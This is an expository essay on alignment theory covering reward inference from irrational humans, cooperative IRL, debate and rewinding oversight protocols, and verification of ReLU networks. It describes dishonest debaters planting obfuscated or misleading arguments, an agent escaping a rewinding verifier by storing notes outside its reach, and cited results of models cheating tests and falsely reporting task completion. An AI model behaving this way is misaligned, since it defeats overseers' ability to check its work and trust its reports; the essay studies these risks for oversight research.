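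Suppose the firm can buy paper from a local supplier or from a cheaper one further away, and the owner has picked the local one in 80 of 100 orders. She may prefer the local supplier and pick what she wants 80% of the time. Or she may prefer the cheaper one, but the local supplier comes first on the order form. In 75% of orders she ticks the top box without reading, and in the other 25% she reads the form and picks what she wants 80% of the time, so she orders locally in 75% + 5% = 80% of cases. Both explanations predict the same record, so another thousand orders would not help the agent choose between them. Yet the agent should buy from the local supplier if the first explanation is right and from the cheaper one if the second is.

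The agent could find out by swapping the two boxes on the form. An owner who errs at random would still order locally 80% of the time, while one who ticks the top box would order locally only 5% of the time. But no experiment of this kind can rule out an owner who wants the cheap supplier and picks the opposite of what she wants 80% of the time. Such an owner seems absurd only because of what we already assume about people.

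The most common model of human error makes the probability of a choice rise exponentially with its reward. For the two suppliers, the probability of a local order is

e^(βr₁) / (e^(βr₁) + e^(βr₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the local and the cheap supplier, and β measures how reliably the owner picks the better option. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. An 80% share of local orders means that β times the difference in reward is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. With β = 1, the owner prefers the local supplier by 1.39, and with β = 2 by 0.69. With β = −1, which describes somebody who tends to choose the worse option, she prefers the cheap one by 1.39. The data don't determine β, so researchers assume that it is positive.

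Reward models in RLHF usually use the same formula for comparisons between two answers. It works well when people's mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

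When two explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would be enough to separate goals from errors. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. They assume that the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

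Even then, every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner turns it into that behaviour. Whatever the agent does, its loss under at least one reward function it can't rule out is at least half of the worst loss any behaviour could cause.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One very short program describes an owner who wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another describes an owner who always wants exactly what she is doing, and a third describes one who wants the opposite of everything she does and always fails to get it. These programs contain little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form.

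The true explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Adding one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner makes the program only slightly longer. The two signs cancel out, so the program predicts the same behaviour, but under this explanation the owner wants the reverse of what she really wants.

The proofs hold for any programming language in which such small changes are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue, for example, that a full account of someone's biases would have to explain why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without this conjecture, the result about opposites means that an agent guided only by simplicity would have no good reason to prefer the owner's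 goal to its reverse.

The agent therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about people that observation alone can't establish. They see some hope, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. Even a weak assumption can help. If the agent assumes that the owner usually picks what she wants when she reads the form, it can rule out the possibility that she picks the opposite of what she wants, and then swap the boxes to test for the habit.

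Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. The agent has to assume that she knows what she wants and says so, but reordering the questions in a survey can be enough to change what people say about their values.

### When the model of her errors is slightly wrong

No model of the owner's errors will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much this matters in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

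The discouraging result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the one the agent infers. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues change the assumed behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, making each of them the person's most likely choice. They consider such a person unlikely in practice, which seems right, since people's habits don't depend on which of their actions an observer recorded.

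The encouraging result requires that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downward by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an option less popular, raising it further won't make the option more popular again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction. Divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

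Suppose the owner prefers the local supplier by 1.39, so the model predicts that she will order locally 80% of the time, but she does so only 75% of the time. With plenty of data, the agent infers a preference of 1.10, an error of 0.29. If all the candidate preferences lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the error to about 0.37.

The owner prefers the cheap supplier by 1.39, so the model predicts 20% local orders, but she makes 80% because she usually ticks the top box. The limit is then about 4, the whole width of the range, so the theorem gives no protection. An approximate model is good enough if it is close to how she behaves, but a model that leaves out a strong habit can infer the opposite of her goal.

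Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, using simulated biases and data from real people. Small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. However, their theory assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the agent had the right model of the person, so it does not address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The theory also measures errors in the inferred reward, not in the resulting behaviour, and they note that in some environments a small reward error can lead to much worse behaviour.

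*Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong type did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. An agent that assumes she is a noisily rational planner concludes that the larger reward can't be much better.

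### A game in which only the human knows the goal

So far the agent has only watched. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets the human teach as well. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the parameter θ that determines this reward, but both know the prior from which θ was drawn, and each observes the other's actions.

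In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips. Considering only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started out thinking all values of θ equally likely would then put θ at 0.75 on average and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot can infer that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.04 less than if she had made two paperclips, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more.

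Such games are usually very hard to solve because a good plan may depend on everything each agent has privately observed, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Here the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that is uncertain about the state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, and the robot only needs to track the current world state and its probabilities for θ.

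This saves an exponential factor, but much of the difficulty remains. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that exact solutions to such planning problems are hard to find in practice. The coordinator also has many rules to choose from. With three possible human actions, there are 3^10, or 59,049, rules if θ has ten values and about 206 trillion if it has 30. If θ consisted of 30 separate yes-or-no preferences, it would have 2^30 values, and the number of rules would have 512 million digits. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies this exponential growth and proposes a more efficient way to calculate plans.

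The solution also describes the best that the owner and the agent could do if they coordinated perfectly before she learned θ. The owner would have to follow her part of the plan, and the agent would have to know that she was. An owner who ticks the top box out of habit is not following the plan. Teaching well is also harder than doing the task, because she has to think about how the agent learns. The framework explains why an agent should treat its owner's goal as unknown and why she should help it learn, but it assumes that they share a prior and that she plays her part without error.

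### The alignment dimension

Other research examines how much feedback an agent needs, whatever method it uses. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies an agent that chooses among answers proposed by an existing model. In training, the agent sees prompts with k proposed answers each, and a person labels every answer good or bad. For a new prompt, it has to pick a good answer from k new proposals.

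The owner's true standard is one of a known class of reward functions, each of which classifies every answer as good or bad. The alignment dimension of the class is the length of the longest list of answer pairs that the class can split in every possible way. Each pair belongs to some prompt, and the class can split a list in every way if, whichever answer we choose from each pair, some reward function in the class classifies all the chosen answers as good and all the others as bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of labelled prompts is enough if and only if this dimension is finite.

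The definition ignores distinctions that the agent doesn't need to learn. Suppose that keeping a folder is always acceptable, while deleting it is acceptable for some folders and not for others, without any pattern. If there are infinitely many folders, the agent can't learn from any finite number of labels which ones it may delete. But the alignment dimension is zero, because there is no folder that is acceptable to delete but not to keep. The agent can keep a folder whenever keeping it is one of the proposals.

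If all k proposals are to delete the folder, the agent deletes it. The theorem assumes that, for practically every prompt, at least a share γ of the existing model's proposals is good, so with enough proposals, at least one is almost certainly good. If the folder holds the only copy of a contract, this assumption is false, and the agent destroys the contract by following the unanimous proposals.

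The agent learns to compare two answers when one is good and the other bad. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of proposals and picks the one that wins most often. If its comparisons are right and there are B bad proposals, every good proposal wins at least B times. A bad proposal can beat only the other bad ones, so it wins at most B − 1 times, and the agent always picks a good one.

The proof supports the headline claim, but the number of labelled prompts needed can be finite and still enormous. The dimension is finite whenever there are finitely many prompts and answers. If the choice is whether to pay or refuse an invoice with 30 features, and every pattern of verdicts is possible, the dimension is 2^30. With six proposals per prompt, the lower bound is then at least 7.5 million labelled prompts in the worst case to get the error reliably below one in eight. For a class with dimension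 10, which is far easier to learn, the upper bound at γ = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.1 is about 148,000 prompts, times a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The theorem also doesn't limit computing time.

The usual approach is to learn a reward function and then pick the answer it scores highest. This can fail even when the dimension is zero, at least if the learned function rates each answer only as good or bad. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a graded reward function would solve this, and how to extend the theory to real preferences, where one answer can be somewhat better than another. Their labels contain no mistakes, so the theorem gives the amount of feedback an agent needs from a person who never errs.

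### How much can one answer convey?

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) instead assumes that human feedback is limited. A person forms a judgment about what she wants and then expresses it, and both steps lose information. The capacity C is the most bits her feedback can convey, on average, about the goal in a given case.

Suppose there are M equally likely goals, and acting on the wrong one causes a loss of at least L. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the average loss is at least

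L × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M).

With M = 1,024 possible goals, log₂ M is 10. If one piece of feedback carries one bit and every wrong action counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is at least 0.8. The formula doesn't contain the number of labels, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome the limit.

The proof supports a narrower conclusion because it assumes that each case has a new goal and that the learner gets only one piece of feedback about it. Labels from other cases then reveal nothing about the new goal. This might describe a chatbot that gets one rating from each new user. But the owner has much the same goals from one invoice to the next, so the learner can combine her answers. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one goal out of 1,024. Applied to all her answers together, Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the probability of error that falls from 0.8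 after one answer to 0.4 after five, and reaches zero after nine.

More labels don't help when two goals lead to exactly the same answers. If the owner always sees the same order form, with the local supplier in the top box, the agent can't tell from any number of her orders whether she prefers that supplier or ticks the top box by habit. The agent needs to ask a different question, such as giving her a form with the boxes swapped.

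Cao also pairs the lower limit on the loss with an upper one. The upper limit includes a term for how much the learner could have absorbed from the data, which Cao bounds by the capacity times the number of labels. With one bit per label, the formula allows a gap of about 0.59 between performance on the training data and on new cases, however many labels there are. The two limits may therefore be far apart, and nobody has measured the capacity for real raters.

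### The claimed trilemma

An agent that learns from many people also has to combine their goals. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *Position* that no RLHF system can represent diverse people, stay robust and remain tractable all at once. They call a system representative if it estimates to within ε the average value that people in the population assign to its behaviour. It is robust if this average stays acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ when conditions change or someone tampers with the system. It is tractable if the samples and computing time it needs grow at most polynomially.

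Sahoo and colleagues' main claim is that a system for a global population needs on the order of 2^d operations to be both representative and robust, where d is the number of dimensions of the context. They say they prove this bound, but they state it without deriving it. In their limitations discussion, they call such results "complexity sketches" that may overstate the computation needed in specific settings.

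Representativeness, as they define it, is easy to achieve for a given system. If people's values lie between 0 and 1, a poll of about 18,400 randomly chosen people estimates their average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Robustness is also easy to test if the tester can draw changed conditions at random and recognise a failure. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Finding a system that passes may be much harder, especially if an adversary chooses the conditions. A proof of the trilemma would have to show that finding such a system takes exponential time.

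The definition of representativeness also does not capture the problem that motivates the paper. Sahoo and colleagues describe annotators in San Francisco who find a direct answer helpful and annotators in Tokyo who find it rude. If 60% of people give the answer a score of 1 and 40% give it 0, an estimate of 0.6 is exactly right, so the system counts as perfectly representative even though it offends 40% of people. Sahoo and colleagues are right that RLHF often favours the majority, but showing that this is unavoidable would require a definition that accounts for how each group fares.

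## Debate and tasks that can be split into checkable steps

The owner can judge a single answer, but she would have to redo a year's accounts to judge them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI models argue about such work in front of her. The models take turns making short statements, and she decides which of them gave her the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge supervises a system whose work it can't fully check.

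### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

Suppose the agent adds up 1,024 payments, and a second model, the critic, disputes the total. The agent then has to state the running total after payment 512. If the critic disputes that figure too, the disagreement lies in the first 512 steps. If the critic accepts it, the disagreement must lie in the last 512.

The next round leaves 256 steps, and after ten rounds only one remains. The agent might claim that the running total was €81,300 before payment 333 and €81,950 after it. The owner looks up payment 333, finds that it was €560, not €650, and declares the critic the winner. If the total is wrong, the critic can always reach a false step like this one. If the total is right and the agent answers truthfully, every step the critic can reach is correct. With twice as many payments, the debate would take one more round, and the owner would still check one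 addition.

Disputes that involve no arithmetic can narrow in the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a model that has written a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The model traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a software library. The model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the firm runs a different version, so the judge only has to check which version the firm runs.

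### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Some questions are easy to judge without a debate. If the owner asks whether the firm can schedule this month's payments so that its account never goes below zero, the agent can show her a schedule and she can check it. Problems where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check form the class NP. It is harder to show that a schedule works no matter which customers pay late, because she would have to consider every combination of late payers. In a debate, the agent proposes a schedule, the critic names the combination most likely to break it, and she checks only that one.

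More rounds let the two sides alternate in this way many times. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Such a computation can have exponentially many steps. Repeated halving keeps the debate short, since 2^100 steps need only 100 rounds. But the debaters have to know the computation's state at its midpoint, and a computer running a billion steps a second would take about 20 trillion years to get there. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge gets the last step right.

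Guan and colleagues object to another assumption, that one of the debaters argues for the correct answer. Oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any of the models. Competition is supposed to produce a truthful debater, because exposing an error wins the game. But if the critic can't see the error, or has learned to ignore such errors, nobody tells the owner about it. Developers' own tests give some reason for caution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. Those models had no opponent to expose them, so we can't infer from these figures how they would behave in a debate.

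### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version of debate that doesn't require debaters with unlimited computing power. They call it doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, not much more than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. The number of human judgments is constant.

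Suppose the agent wants to delete 1,024 files from the shared folder. For each file, it writes one line explaining why nobody needs that file. The critic reads all the lines and points to line 613, which is about the only signed copy of a contract. The owner then judges that line. Even if a dishonest agent used years of computing time to make the list misleading, the critic would still have only 1,024 lines to check, once each.

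Requiring the agent to write out its whole argument limits the critic's work. If the agent could leave parts unwritten, the critic might have to reconstruct them to find the error, and that could take far longer than it took the agent to hide it. In the software example, though, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Nobody could write out the argument for a computation with 2^100 steps, so doubly-efficient debate covers fewer problems than the original version.

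The debaters also have to know how the owner would judge each line. The theorem assumes they have access to the same source of human judgments as the judge, but in practice they would have to predict the owner's answers. A critic that had not learned how much a signed copy matters to her would pass over line 613.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judgments that are partly random. They also formalised the main theorem for this case in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that an owner and her agent meet them.

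### A flaw that neither side can find

When debaters write out only the disputed part of an argument, a dishonest debater can exploit the parts left unwritten. In 2020, Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, even if both know it exists. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments, which suggests that debaters may produce them unintentionally.

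Suppose, for example, that the agent claims 8,051 is prime. It splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The critic works out that 8,051 is 83 times 97 and disputes the range that contains 83. Now suppose the number is a 600-digit product of two randomly chosen 300-digit primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to find those primes, and RSA encryption depends on that. Yet the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding a divisor.

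Both debaters can run this test and find that the agent is wrong. But the critic can't determine which of the ten ranges to dispute. If it guesses, its chance of choosing the range that contains a particular divisor in each of ten rounds is one in ten billion, and the debate would last for hundreds of rounds, so the critic loses even though it is right.

This can't happen in the original theorem, because a critic with unlimited computing power would find the divisors. It can't happen in doubly-efficient debate either, because the agent would need too many lines, one for every possible divisor, while an honest debater could write out the steps of the Miller–Rabin test. Few disputes about office work can be settled by a test like this. If the agent claims that ten thousand pages of a supplier's records contain no sign of fraud, the critic may have good statistical grounds for doubting it but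 be unable to point to a page that shows fraud.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate gives the critic an easier task. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it will challenge as too high or too low. The models repeat this process on that subclaim until the last round, when a person judges what is left.

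Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. The prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low. If that subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1, the difference between 100% and 90%. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. The subclaim is true nine times out of ten, so the prover gains nothing on average, and an obfuscated argument no longer gives it an advantage. In the full protocol, a person's judgment settles only the last of these bets. In the earlier ones, the prover bets on how the estimator's probabilities for a claim will differ from those it later assigns to the claim's parts.

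Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every fixed prover there is an estimator whose probabilities that prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator's work is a limited multiple of the prover's. The estimator can query the prover's own model, so it can use whatever the prover knows. Otherwise, a prover that knew which subclaim was false could gain an advantage by picking it.

The proof shows that this estimator exists but doesn't give developers a practical way to build it, because its algorithm repeatedly compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. Ordinary training would have to find a good estimator another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

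### Stable and fragile arguments

The protocol must also reward a truthful prover. This requires that the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and that its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies found that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn this. In the worst case, exactly ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong every time. Each of the 40 is then wrong a quarter of the time and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

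A mathematical proof with 60 steps is different, because one wrong step invalidates it. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof is wrong 60% of the time, so ρ is 60. ρ can't exceed the number of subclaims, because at worst their probabilities of error add up. For any argument, we therefore need to know how far ρ is below that number. The list of files to delete does badly because all 1,024 of its lines have to be right.

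An estimator could exploit a fragile argument by giving each of the 60 steps a 98.3% chance of being right and adding that exactly one is wrong. The conclusion would then seem certain to be false, although each probability was off by less than two points, so an honest prover could gain little by disputing any of them. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, which lets an honest prover recover its early losses if the argument is stable enough.

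When the prover has only a fragile argument, it loses on average, even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe kind of error, because the estimator's guarantee against false arguments doesn't require stability. They suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for evidence like that in the drug studies. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how that version defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

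The theorem's conditions are demanding even for stable arguments. Suppose each claim rests on six pieces of evidence, four of which support it, and each of these rests on six more, down through five levels. Losing one of the four would destroy the majority, so ρ is again 4. In expectation, the honest prover earns only 1/4^6, or 1/4,096, of the stake in the last round. With ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions once training reaches an equilibrium, but only if the prover's knowledge and the argument's stability each fail on at most one question in about 410,000.

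For questions described in 30 bits, the bound on one such debate is about 10^21 queries to the prover's model, ignoring constants. The argument has only 7,776 pieces of evidence at its lowest level, so writing it out would take far less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debate to need less computation than the written argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, q. In their formula, each added level multiplies the computation for a debate by ρ² and the length of the written argument by q, so debate can need less only if q is greater than ρ². With ρ = 4, that means at least 17 subclaims, and another factor in the bound, 2^(3q), then exceeds two quadrillion. A trained estimator may need far less computation, but the bound alone gives no reason to prefer prover-estimator debate for arguments short enough to write down.

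### One model that forgets

At the end of a prover-estimator debate, the prover has to present its evidence without memory of the debate, so that it can't adapt the evidence to the dispute. Guan and colleagues base their rewinding protocol on this kind of forgetting. The protocol needs only one model, which doesn't have to be trusted. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) had already replaced the two debaters with a single model, but the verifier had to do much more work.

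The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. Its proof requires a formula for every step of the computation, and nobody has one for a step that asks the owner for her judgment. IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general for computations that consult such a black box, so Guan and colleagues limit their protocol to robust computations, which tolerate a small share of wrong judgments.

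The model first fixes a list of all the answers it claims the owner would give. Given these answers, the rest is an ordinary computation that the verifier can check by standard methods. The verifier then picks some of the listed answers at random and compares them with the owner's. In the digit-recognition test, at least about 31% of the answers had to be wrong to change the result. If the result was false, the chance that 77 random checks would all miss the errors was therefore less than one in two trillion. The verifier needed so few judgments for this reason, however large the computation was.

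The list is too long to send, so the model only answers questions about it. A dishonest model could make up each answer to fit its earlier ones. To prevent this, the verifier resets the model before each question to the point when it fixed the list.

Guan and colleagues prove that, for a general computation, a single run accepts a false result with probability at most one third, even if the model has unlimited computing power. Further runs can make this probability as small as the verifier wants. Each run needs on the order of 1/ε judgments, where ε is the share of wrong answers that the computation tolerates. The model's work is roughly proportional to the length of the computation, but in the largest tests it took about 60 times as long as doing the computation directly.

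The guarantee fails if the model can store anything in a place that the verifier doesn't rewind. An office agent could, for example, leave a note in a shared folder or send itself an e-mail. The verifier would have to rewind every such place too, or block the agent's access to it during the questioning.

The test also provides little evidence about whether real tasks are robust. Its task was to determine whether most of the judgments agreed, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated this from a similar number of random judgments without a model. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation processes the judgments further or uses earlier ones to choose later questions, and the computation in this test did neither.

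### Learning what the judge accepts

A model may not find a winning argument even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues criticise earlier work on debate for ignoring how the models learn. They also doubt that any AI system will solve the worst instances of hard problems, based on a standard conjecture that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. This doubt counts against the original theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate avoids part of this objection because its honest debater needs only polynomial time, but it too assumes that the debaters already know what the judge will accept.

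In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of questions and learn only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. They know that the judge comes from a given class, but not which judge it is. The paper defines a debate learning dimension for each class of judges. If the debaters cooperate and the judge is always right, this dimension equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes on the worst series of questions.

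Competition can fail in this setting. Suppose the agent must say each day whether it may archive newsletters, and it supports its answer with one of two arguments. One argument makes the owner see the truth whatever the critic says. With the other, she sides with the critic. The agent doesn't know which argument is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after losing.

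A quarter of the time, the agent starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic agrees with the agent, so does the owner, and the agent repeats the mistake every day. If the critic always contradicts the agent, the agent makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it settles on the right answer. But in the worst case every critic loses every time, so the critic that agrees counts as optimal if we judge critics by how often they lose in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose to count only the rounds that a critic lost but could have won.

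Even with this better measure, they construct a case in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers look more closely at cooperation. But this result assumes that both cooperating debaters try to find the right answer, and developers set models against each other because they can't assume that. The theory also still addresses the worst case, which is now an adversarial series of questions instead of the hardest computation.

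In debate, a judge's wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues' lower bound on the number of mistakes is proportional to kd, where k is the number of wrong verdicts and d is the dimension. It has a matching upper bound of 16kd on average. With d = 10 and a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds, the upper bound is 1.6 mistakes per round, so it guarantees nothing. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the answer after each guess, and its rate of mistakes eventually falls to about the rate of wrong answers. A debater can't recover as easily because it never sees the true answer.

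### When the judge is wrong

Debate saves the owner time by resting the outcome on a single judgment, so one mistake can make the outcome wrong. Suppose she misjudges 1% of the lines in the agent's list of files, which is about ten lines. If she checked lines at random, this would rarely matter. But a dishonest agent that knows her weaknesses can put its false claim on one of those ten lines. The critic points to that line, and she sides with the agent. She could therefore be right about 99% of all lines and still judge every such debate wrongly. Asking several people helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they all make the same ones.

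*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, co-written by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, applies this concern to AI safety research. Some of that research involves what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. For example, researchers may test a method on a small model that they have deliberately made to misbehave, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the result about a much larger model. Training on human approval makes this problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

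The results from the separate parts also have to be combined correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes ten research papers that each suggest a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose each paper would miss such a model 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and makes them all fail, the risk is at least 10%, about a million times higher. The paper argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence.

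Stability partly helps, because its definition allows for correlated errors. In the drug example, independent errors would overturn the conclusion in less than one in a hundred billion cases, but the guarantee only limits that chance to 4%, because it covers every possible correlation. This bound still depends on the chance of error in each study, and it rises to at least 40% if all the studies share a method that has a 10% chance of being wrong. The theorem also assumes that every subclaim is simply true or false, whereas a safety assessment has to combine estimates such as "probably honest in situations like these".

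Robust computations can also tolerate some mistakes by the owner. Suppose a result changes only if more than 30% of the judgments are wrong, and the owner misjudges 10% of the questions. Her mistakes alone can't change the result. To report a false result, a model would have to answer more than 30% of the questions wrongly, and at most 10% could match her own mistakes. She would disagree with its answers to at least 20% of the questions, so random checks would soon find a wrong answer. Relying on many judgments takes more of the owner's time than a single verdict, but it protects her better against her own errors.

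The experiments so far provide little evidence about judges with systematic faults. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. The two debating programs saw the whole image, and one of them argued for the wrong digit. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2% when the debaters chose them.

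Part of that gain may come from giving the judge an easier choice. As Guan and colleagues describe the experiment, the judge in a debate only had to choose between the two digits that the debaters claimed, while with random pixels it had to pick one of ten. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, since they could only reveal what was in the image. An agent that argues in words can make false statements, and the owner has to notice them.

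More recent experiments mostly use language models as both debaters and judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in them that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard question sets. Researchers can measure accuracy on these questions because they already know the answers, but that also makes the questions unlike the fuzzy tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests two kinds of task that are closer to the fuzzy ones. One is work that an expert can judge easily and a layperson can't, so a layperson can act as judge and the expert can check the verdict. The other is research that people finished after the models' training cutoff.

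## Proving that a finished system is safe

Debate and rewinding check one answer at a time, so the owner has to repeat the check for each new one. A proof about the agent itself would cover every answer it could give. Some ordinary software comes with such proofs. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that we trust a sorting algorithm because we can prove that it sorts every possible list, not because it has sorted many lists correctly.

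Verifying a system in this sense means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Suppose the office agent uses a small neural network to set customers' discounts. The owner might want a proof that no order of up to €1,000 gets a discount above 4%.

### Why the cases multiply

Many verification tools work on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

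Suppose the discount network has two units and one input, x, the size of the order in hundreds of euros. The units output max(0, x − 2) and max(0, x − 5), and the discount, in percent, is the first output minus the second. If both units are off, the discount is 0. If only the first is on, it is x − 2, and if both are on, it is 3. The second can't be on alone, because x would have to be above 5 and below 2. In each of these three cases the discount is a linear function of x, which is easy to check. Three short checks therefore prove that no order of any size gets more than 3%.

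Each additional unit can double the number of on-off patterns. With 20 units there are up to 1,048,576 patterns, and with 300 units the maximum has 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless verified networks with 300 units, when earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20. Its method looks for an input that breaks the condition. It lets units temporarily violate the on-off rule, repairs the violations one by one, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has to. It could ignore many of the units.

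The 45 networks came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

### NP-hard, coNP-complete and undecidable

This success doesn't extend to every network. Katz and colleagues studied whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies certain linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others, such as an order under €1,000 that gets a discount above 4%. We can check any proposed order by running the network once, so the problem is in NP.

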